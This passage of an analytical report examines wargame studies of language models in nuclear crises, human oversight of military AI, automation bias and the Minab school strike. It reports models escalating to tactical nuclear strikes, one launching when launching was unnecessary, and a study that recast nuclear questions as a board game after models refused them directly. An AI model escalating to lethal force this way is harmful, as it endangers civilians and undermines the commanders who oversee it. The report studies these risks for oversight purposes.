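In the enlarged version, GPT-3.5 made about the same choices as the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. Some of the differences were towards restraint, as all three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets.

To compare overall aggressiveness, the researchers subtracted each team's de-escalatory actions from its aggressive ones. The models were more aggressive when they wrote out a discussion first than when they chose directly. With the discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' level of aggression, and GPT-4o exceeded it. Whether a model looked more aggressive than the experts therefore depended on the model and on how the researchers asked for its decision.

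People were somewhat less likely than the models to turn aggressive after a de-escalatory first move. On the second move, 65 per cent of human teams took aggressive action, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. With so few human teams, the true human figure could be from about 50 to 78 per cent, so the gap with GPT-4 may be due to chance.

The models also responded oddly to instructions. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model's choices, so a government could not have made these models more cautious by telling them to act like cautious people.

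The study is limited as a test of escalation because no team had to deal with a response it had provoked. The organisers wrote China's behaviour in advance, and a team's first move did not affect the situation it faced on its second.

In the George Mason University game, where staff did respond to each committee, the China team invaded two islands only when it faced the more cautious committee, which GPT-4 played. That single result shows why a low rate of escalation does not by itself indicate good judgement.

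### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, tested newer models in longer crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

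A turn had three phases:

1. In the reflection phase, the model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. It then forecast the opponent's next action and said how confident it was.
3. It announced an intention, called the signal, and privately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time.

The models picked from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number, from −95 to 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions. Nine games had no deadline, only a 40-turn maximum, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The side ahead at the deadline won, unless one side had already won outright.

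| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the tactical nuclear level | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

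Threats rarely calmed an opponent. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time. This resembles the escalation spirals people fear in flash wars, though the game set the pace and faster decisions brought no advantage.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games with and without a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear level in one of six games without a deadline, counting both sides of its game against itself, and in all eight games with one. In a 15-turn contest for mining rights, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, it held back for most of the first 18 turns, and Gemini began treating its warnings as bluffs. GPT-5.2 then launched several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19.

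A model that looks safe in tests without deadlines may therefore behave differently under time pressure, which is when a military would most want its help. But Payne's scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories, so the games can't show how much of the change came from the deadlines.

The table also makes GPT-5.2 look more willing to start an all-out nuclear war than it was. Under Payne's rules, any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved it one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and the tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game.

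The accidents still count against GPT-5.2, because it had already escalated to levels where an accident could be catastrophic. If each action carries a 10 per cent risk of an accident, ten actions carry a 65 per cent risk of at least one. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the tournament's games.

### The 95 per cent figure and the rules behind it

League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks, cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Payne does write this in his discussion of the nuclear taboo. In his main results, however, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

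Both statements can be true, since each means 20 games out of 21. In the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond signalling, so that game could be the exception in both counts. A larger problem is that Payne counts every action rated 450 or higher as tactical use, including two that are only threats, one to target the enemy's cities and one to carry out a strategic strike after a final warning. He mentions three cases in which a state made threats at this level without the full consequences of nuclear use. The share of games in which someone fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be below 95 per cent, and the table's rates for each model may also be too high.

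The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the higher action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession would usually lose territory. The victory conditions included no penalty for civilian deaths. The models did not see the rungs' numbers, but they saw the territory change and could learn from it.

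Some briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned of an imminent nuclear attack and said that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another acknowledged the nuclear taboo, then said that "all options must be considered" when a nation faces annihilation. Human players who took those instructions seriously might have launched nuclear weapons too. Payne calls the models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but no president has faced a crisis in which the side that chose the higher rung on the escalation ladder gained more territory.

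The rules can't explain why the models behaved differently. Claude often threatened the enemy's cities but never attacked them. GPT-5.2's restraint made it lose every game it played against another model when there was no deadline. A military that chose its system by overall wins would have picked Claude, which won two thirds of its games and made strategic threats in most of them. Choosing a system by its wins in a game like this could therefore favor escalation.

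### Asking the same question five times

Models escalated much less in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, published in August 2026. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

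In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

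Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost never recommended using a nuclear weapon in the benchmark, but it reached the tactical nuclear level in every deadline game in Payne's tournament. The benchmark asks one question at a time, has no opponent or score, and always offers the option not to escalate. A buyer who read only one of the studies would get a very different impression of the model from a buyer who read only the other.

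The models' recommendations in the benchmark also changed with the name of the country they advised. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended a nuclear option in an average of 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. The differences may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But if Blue's staff used such a model to play Red, Red's name alone could make an attack look more likely.

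Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It increased the nuclear share significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

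Four of the seven authors work for Scale AI, which sells AI services to the US military and so has an interest in how the military tests models. The other three work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The authors have released the scenarios and answers, so outsiders can check the results, and they oppose using language models to make nuclear decisions. But they collected no answers from people, so the study cannot show whether 8 or 23 per cent is more than a group of generals would have chosen.

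### Reasoning in Japanese

Even the language of a model's reasoning can change its decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last round of a simple contest between two invented nations. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons. If it launches, it wins at once, and the enemy can't retaliate. The instructions tell the model to win and don't mention civilians or morality.

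In one version, the model's side holds 55 per cent of a disputed resource against the enemy's 10 per cent, and will win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of English runs, but in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese runs. When its side was losing badly, the language made little difference: it launched in 97 per cent of runs in English and 90 per cent in Japanese.

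Touchent then separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning, using the version in which launching was unnecessary.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Question in English** | 93% | 37% |
| **Question in Japanese** | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning had the larger effect. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English also raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, so asking for more thought did not make it more careful. Among the 30 English runs without that instruction, the model launched in 1 of the 13 where its reasoning used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The moral words may have influenced the choice, or something else may have led to both the words and the choice.

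Using Japanese does not reliably prevent launches. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and three other models launched in most runs in every language. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often in Japanese than in English when launching was unnecessary, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese.

Touchent also had to present the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. People feel little guilt about destroying imaginary countries in board games, so the 93 per cent launch rate gives little idea of how a model would compare with a person who believed the missiles were real.

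### Goals or training text

Panda and Reddie attribute escalation to the models' training text. League and Dawson quote them as saying that this text is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies, deterrence theory" and the logic of nuclear war, with relatively little reasoning about de-escalation. On this account, a model given a description of a crisis continues it the way such texts usually do. This is plausible, since people may write much more about dramatic threats than about quiet compromises.

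League and Dawson instead suspect that the game's objectives led to the escalation. In their border-dispute game, the AI players used nuclear weapons only after the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

Touchent's results give some support to the training-text explanation. He notes that Japanese has a family of words for people and objects that survived the atomic bombs, and suggests that reasoning in Japanese may bring up associations with the victims. But he could not inspect the models' training data, and most of the models he tested showed no such effect.

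Training text also can't easily explain why models differ. Their developers probably used much of the same public text, yet one model in the benchmark recommended nuclear options almost three times as often as another. Later training, in which people rate a model's answers, may matter as much. Payne suggests this later training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but acknowledges nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

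Goals don't fully explain escalation either. In Payne's games without a deadline, Claude and GPT-5.2 played under the same rules for winning, but Claude escalated while GPT-5.2 held back. League and Dawson accept that they had too few runs to decide between the two explanations. In their game, unlike Payne's, players had no assigned goal at first, and throughout they described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. A menu with many nuclear options might suggest actions that a player would not have thought of.

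Both explanations could be partly right. A goal might lead a model to escalate, while its training text determines how much escalation it treats as normal.

### Why so few studies include people

Human players are slow and expensive. If each of Payne's 329 turns took two teams of five people half an hour, the tournament would take about 1,650 person-hours. AI players can finish hundreds of games in hours.

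Experts also disagree with one another, which is partly why Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison. They would have needed answers from a wide range of people. Twenty retired American officers might give a precise average that doesn't reflect how Indian diplomats, or even serving American officers, would answer.

People playing a wargame are still an imperfect guide to how real leaders would act. Players know that nobody will die, and League and Dawson note that games give them a strong bias towards action. Real crises can't supply the missing evidence, because no nuclear-armed state has used a nuclear weapon against another. Payne warns of survivorship bias in this record. It may be excellent because people are careful, or because the worst crises happened to end well.

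This makes it reasonable to compare machines with people who play the same game, as long as nobody uses the result to estimate how often either would start a real war. If people and machines escalate equally in a game that rewards escalation, the game is probably the cause. But a government has reason to worry about giving machines command if they escalate much more than people under the same rules.

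### What one answer can hide

Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but a commander may still ask a model for advice in a crisis. Suppose Blue's commander asks what to do about the cutters around the island, and the model would recommend opening fire in one out of five runs on the same report. If she asks once, she will probably get calmer advice and never learn that the model sometimes recommends firing, but there is a one-in-five chance that she will see only the recommendation to fire.

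She would need 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once, or 59 if the software recommended opening fire in only one run out of 20. Five identical answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because software that recommends opening fire 13 per cent of the time will go five runs in a row without recommending it about half the time.

Taking a majority vote or reducing the randomness in the model's choice of words would make the advice steadier, but either would hide disagreement that the commander needs to know about. When five officers disagree in a meeting, she can hear it and ask why.

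More runs also can't correct a bias that every run shares. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred readings will give the same wrong weight. The commander's staff would learn more by removing the dawn deadline, giving Red a different name or asking a different model. If the advice to open fire disappears without the deadline, it depends more on the wording than on the cutters.

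### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better experiment would vary the suspected causes independently. The organisers could write several crises and run each with or without an order to settle the dispute on the model's own terms, with a menu of moves or free-form moves, and with or without a 12-turn deadline. Three models would each play 50 games under each of the eight combinations, or 1,200 games in all.

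Invented results for two of the causes show why the combinations matter.

| Games with nuclear use | Free-form moves | Menu of actions |
|---|---|---|
| **No assigned goal** | 5% | 15% |
| **Assigned goal** | 20% | 70% |

Someone who compared only the game with neither feature and the game with both would see a rise from 5 to 70 per cent but could not tell what caused it. In the full table, a goal adds 15 points when players write their own moves and 55 when they choose from a menu. The organisers would therefore conclude that each feature makes the other's effect much larger.

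Every game would also count towards each comparison. A model's 400 games would include 200 with a goal and 200 without, which would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 30 to 44 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The organisers would have to remove Payne's rule that the higher action gains territory, since it would favour escalation under every combination. They should also begin with a scripted opponent, so that one aggressive player doesn't change the other's results. The models could then play each other to show whether their reactions build on one another. Judges who don't know the conditions would sort the free-form moves into the same levels as the menu.

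The effect of training text needs to be tested separately. Researchers could take a model that anyone can download and train one copy further on histories of threats and wars, and another on histories of crises that ended in compromise. If the first copy escalated more in the same games, that would directly support Panda and Reddie's explanation.

Human teams would play the same games with the same briefings. The enlarged version of Lamparth and colleagues' study had 48 teams. With 24 on each side of a comparison, the organisers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in nuclear use from 30 to 68 per cent. They would need about 400 teams to match the precision of the model games. At four or five people per team, that is roughly 1,800 experts, more than eight times as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited.

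## Does a human who must approve still decide?

In the island dispute, suppose the escort order goes to the frigate only after Blue's commander presses a button marked "approve". The decision is hers only if she could realistically refuse. That takes four things:

- time to examine the recommendation while it is still useful;
- information that doesn't come from the software, such as her memory of what Red's president promised on television;
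- enough skill to recognise a bad plan;
- authority to say no without wrecking her career.

A shortage of any one of these can undo the benefit of the others. An officer with a whole day to think may still approve a bad plan if she reads only the software's own summary.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses in Washington made a similar point to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said AI had cut the time taken for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Her testimony explains how approval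 could become a formality, but experiments are needed to measure how often people accept bad advice.

### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have information that should make them doubt it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

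Operators can cause deaths by trusting an automated system too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the automatic identification system of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that the crews' usual practice favoured the automatic settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the opposite mistake. By their account, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as an airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

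Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their first answer or switch. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

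People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored people's background in AI on an index that combined quiz answers, experience and general familiarity. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge trust AI too much because they haven't yet learned its limits.

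Switching is sometimes right, though, so people who rarely switch may be ignoring good advice as well as bad. Better evidence for education comes from participants who had done poorly in practice. Their accuracy in using the AI's advice rose with their background in AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the survey group in 9 per cent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the survey group, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

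The results for good advice are harder to interpret. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of all trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 per cent. If the AI was right about half the time, cadets would have rejected good advice in nearly nine cases out of ten. The study counted advice as followed only when someone switched answers, so the figure probably includes many cadets who already had the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

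It is encouraging that the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but their training may not be the reason. They took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They also had to identify an aircraft in seconds, which is very different from reviewing a campaign plan. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want the experiment repeated with sergeants and with officers well into their careers.

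An adviser that is almost always right may make the problem worse. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### What an override costs

Suppose an AI recommends 100 plans and 97 are sound, the same share as for the best tool in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment. A reviewer catches half of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the sound ones. On average, she removes 1.5 bad plans (half of 3) and discards 4.85 sound ones (5 per cent of 97). If losing a sound plan does as much harm as carrying out a bad one, the military would do better without her review. But if carrying out a bad plan does ten times as much harm, she prevents harm equal to losing 15 sound plans while discarding only 4.85.

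Her gains and losses balance when a bad plan does about 3.2 times as much harm as losing a good one. That threshold rises quickly as the AI improves, even if she stays just as attentive.

| Sound recommendations | Bad plans caught per 100 | Sound plans lost per 100 | Review pays if a bad plan costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1.5 | 4.85 | 3.2 lost good plans |
| 99% | 0.5 | 4.95 | 9.9 lost good plans |
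| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5.0 | 100 lost good plans |

If the reviewer grows careless because the AI is usually right, a bad plan must do even more harm, relative to the loss of a good one, for her review to be worthwhile. When the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches one in ten bad plans is worth having only if a bad plan does about 50 times as much harm as losing a good one.

The table assumes that she does not replace the plans she refuses. If she substitutes her own, and 48 per cent of them are sound, as with the human options in DASH-3, then about 3.3 of her 6.35 replacements will be bad. Adding the 1.5 bad plans she missed gives 4.8, compared with 3 if she had approved everything. At least 76 per cent of her replacements must be sound for her to do no worse than approving everything. A mediocre planner may therefore be useful if she can stop an order and ask for another,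 but harmful if she writes the replacement herself.

Suppose headquarters reviews her record and finds that about three quarters of her overrides (4.85 out of 6.35) rejected sound plans. Anyone who counts every override equally will see her as an obstacle, even if the few bad plans she stopped would have sunk a ship. Relying on average accuracy pushes a military towards delegation because the average hides differences in how much harm mistakes do.

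Strategic decisions may be an exception, since an avoidable war could easily do more harm than 100 missed opportunities. Strategic decisions are also too rare to establish that an AI is right 97 per cent of the time. And no judge can say whether it is sound to risk war over forty soldiers without first deciding what the island is worth.

High stakes are a stronger reason to let humans veto escalation than to let them escalate against the AI's advice. If the AI recommends holding fire and a frightened president overrules it, the override starts the war.

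### The chocolate factory

Hill and Gerras, who expect machines to surpass human commanders, doubt that a reviewer in a fast war would do the checking. *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, the second article in their War Room series, compares the reviewer to the heroine of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, Lucy hides chocolates in her clothes. The supervisor sees that none has gone past unwrapped and orders the belt to run faster.

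A headquarters could go the same way. If 40 recommendations arrive every hour and a proper check takes three minutes, one officer can handle 20. After six hours, 120 are waiting, and many are out of date. Her colleagues are too busy to help, and military culture discourages giving up, so Hill and Gerras expect her to improvise:

- She may bundle decisions, approving "this morning's supply plan" without noticing that it includes sending a frigate through Red's cutters.
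- She may accept each recommendation without the checks that the procedure requires.
- She may change the system's settings without permission, for example by shortening the summaries or letting the AI handle more decisions alone.

Each of these shortcuts clears the queue while leaving her formally in charge, so Hill and Gerras call the result an illusion of human control. They also fear that such shortcuts will become routine and cause failures elsewhere, because other parts of the system depend on her checks.

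The mechanism is plausible, but they offer little evidence of how often it happens. Their main military example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select targets in Gaza. One user said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the important decision was a rule set higher up, which a more attentive operator could not have corrected.

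Hill and Gerras conclude that AI with the power to make lethal decisions is probably inevitable. But a supervisor whose workers can't wrap items as fast as a conveyor belt delivers them could also slow the belt or hire more wrappers. A ship under missile attack has no such option, because the enemy sets the pace. In a planned bombing campaign, however, the attacker largely chooses how many targets to hit on the first day.

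### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a cruise missile struck an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, while Military Times reports at least 168 deaths.

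In March an unnamed American official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The Associated Press (2026) reported that President Trump later said he did not think so, and that he had not read the Pentagon's report.

The general use of AI in the campaign is well documented. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. According to Military Times, Maven uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said people made the final decisions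 about what to attack and when.

AI's part in the strike on the school remains an allegation. The Straits Times, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Pentagon investigators found over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old imagery among the causes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which also draws on Bloomberg, stresses that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI independently decided to attack the site.

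Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officers blamed people. They said the naval compound was probably on a list of targets that analysts had built over decades. People would normally have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but this doesn't show that anyone did so in this case.

The accounts largely agree that the intelligence record was out of date. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. A reviewer who consulted only that database would have seen a military site, however long she looked. She would have had the authority to stop the strike, since Albergotti's military sources said a known school would have come off the list, but she lacked independent information about the site. Requiring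 more officers to approve the strike would not have solved this problem, because officers relying on the same false record could all have missed the error.

AI might have helped by searching outside the targeting database, since the school had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public maps and send any discrepancy to a person. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This verification gives the reviewer a second source only if the software looks beyond the targeting database.

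Minab was a targeting failure. The decisions to go to war and to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours were strategic, and none of these accounts attributes them to AI. But the number of targets affects how carefully people can check each one. If 20 reviewers split 1,000 targets and each works 24 hours, they can spend about 29 minutes on each target. With 200 targets, they could spend nearly two and a half hours on each.

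### Decisions that take days

Many strategic decisions allow hours or days for deliberation. In October 1962, President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine six days after learning about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Blue's garrison has four days' supply of water, so Blue's ministers could consult diplomats, telephone Red's government or ask another AI system before sending the frigate. Hill and Gerras's argument about speed applies much less to these decisions than to a missile warning like the one Petrov received, which leaves only minutes.

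Those days help only if leaders use them to learn something new. A minister dealing with ten other problems may spend only 20 minutes thinking about the island. If her staff used the same software to summarise the intelligence, write the options and forecast Red's response, three more days may just give her more pages based on the same assumptions. Events can also narrow her choices while she waits. If a commander has already let the software move the frigate within range of Red's coast, calling it back may look like a retreat.

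As an easy precaution, the minister can write down her preferred course, with reasons, before she sees the AI's. The participants in the aircraft experiments also had to answer first. If her view and the AI's differ, her staff can look for the fact or value that explains why. If she always sees the recommendation first, she and everyone else may be unable to tell what she would have chosen without it.

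### What records of overrides would show

Records from real headquarters could show whether reviewers are making decisions or just approving what the AI recommends, but the override rate alone would not be enough. If 97 per cent of recommendations are sound, a perfect reviewer would reject an average of three in every 100, and about 5 per cent of batches of 100 would contain nothing to reject. A reviewer who approves all 100 may therefore have checked every recommendation or none of them.

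A useful record would include the reviewer's initial opinion, the time she spent, the other sources she opened, her decision and what happened afterwards. Analysts could then compare quiet days with busy ones. If checks shrink from three minutes to 20 seconds when the queue grows, and reviewers stop catching bad plans, Hill and Gerras are right about that headquarters. Human approval still works there if reviewers catch bad plans at the same rate on busy days as on quiet ones.

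Bad recommendations are too rare to make this comparison quickly. If 3 per cent are bad, it would take more than 3,000 recommendations to produce 100 bad ones. Organisers could instead plant errors during exercises. If a group of reviewers caught 50 out of 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 40 and 60 per cent. Some planted errors should be in the database, because a reviewer can't catch those by checking the AI's reasoning.

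Rejected plans are also hard to judge because nobody carries them out to see whether they would have worked. An outside panel could assess a sample of approved and rejected plans without knowing which were which. It should weigh mistakes by severity as well as count them, so that a reviewer who delays ten deliveries but prevents one disaster doesn't appear to have failed.

There will never be enough strategic decisions to calculate a reliable catch rate. Records could still show whether a leader had another source of information, whether anyone disagreed and whether she had time to change her mind. The Minab investigation could answer similar questions about a targeting decision, including which images the reviewers saw and how long they had. According to The Straits Times, Pentagon officials intend to withhold the report at least until after the November 2026 midterm elections, although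 the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way.

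## Are states under pressure to adopt, and do limits hold?

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the Minab strike, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". Documents like this one help test the claim that rivalry pushes states to adopt AI decision-makers. If the claim is right, officials should be able to point to a rival's system that actually exists. The test also depends on whether the software they are buying gives advice or makes decisions.

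### The January 2026 strategy

The strategy set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" at the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another, Ender's Foundry, is to speed up simulation so that the United States stays ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries". Project Grant is to replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure". That description is too vague to show what the software would do, but this project may come closest to strategic judgement because deterrence is a strategic matter.

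Carrying out a kill chain goes further than decision support, and the strategy doesn't specify which steps a person must take.

Hegseth justified the hurry by calling military AI a race in which "speed wins". He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. In the adoption game, this assumes that accidents do little harm compared with falling behind. Hegseth did not estimate the harm from either.

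He named no rival country, and he wrote that the United States should "build on its lead over our adversaries", so by his own account he wasn't trying to catch up with a machine a rival already had. A country in the lead can still feel pressure, because its lead can shrink. But the strategy shows only that American officials talk about a race, and it contains no evidence about any rival's planning software.

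Much of the pressure in the strategy comes from inside the department. Offices must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Officials will measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it, and how it affects missions. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying of the office in charge, "Speed wins; speed dominates." Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. That rule could discourage the exercises that would keep officers able to take over from the software, whether or not rivals continue their own work on AI.

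An earlier programme, Thunderforge, has a narrower purpose. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, hired Scale AI to bring AI agents into campaign planning and wargaming, first for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The agents' role is advisory: they help staffs draft plans and test them in simulations. Scale AI promised human oversight. The office argued that decades-old planning methods could not keep up with modern war. The programme's sponsors justified it by the speed of war in general rather than by a particular Chinese or Russian system.

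### A wargame for future generals

In September 2026 Hegseth announced that officers hoping to become one-star generals or admirals would have to take a simulated combat test, the Joint Warfighter Evaluation. Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026) describes six versions of the test, based on internal plans that Fox News obtained. About 900 Army colonels will take a written test and then play a digital wargame. About 1,330 Air Force colonels will have two hours of online analysis followed by a one-hour simulation, and about 308 Navy captains will travel to the Naval War College for a game against an opposing force. In some versions an AI opponent responds to the officer's moves. The Joint Staff will test 50 to 60 students in an evaluation that ends with an "AI-enabled execution phase" in Norfolk, Virginia, according to Anews' *Pentagon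 chief announces new test for promotions to general* (2026).

Hegseth's stated reason was that he wants to choose commanders for "proven competence, not paper credential". He did not say that a rival tests its officers this way, and the plans do not let AI decide who is promoted. If anything, the test suggests that the Pentagon expects people to keep commanding, since it would otherwise have little reason to measure how well they do it.

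The test could still change which officers get command. An officer who spends the first half of a one-hour simulation asking whether the fight is worth having may score badly. Ambitious colonels will also practise against the AI opponent they expect to face, and may learn its habits instead of an enemy's.

A single game is also a noisy measure. Suppose one colonel would win 60 per cent of such games and another 50 per cent. If each plays once, there is a 20 per cent chance that the weaker one wins and the stronger one loses, and a 50 per cent chance that they get the same result.

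The first officers will take the test between February and June 2027, before promotion boards meet from July to September. Stuart Scheller, the Pentagon adviser in charge, said performance reports would remain the "bedrock" of promotion and that nobody had decided how much the new scores would count. If the scores count heavily, thousands of officers' careers will depend partly on whether they can beat a program.

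### China's virtual commander

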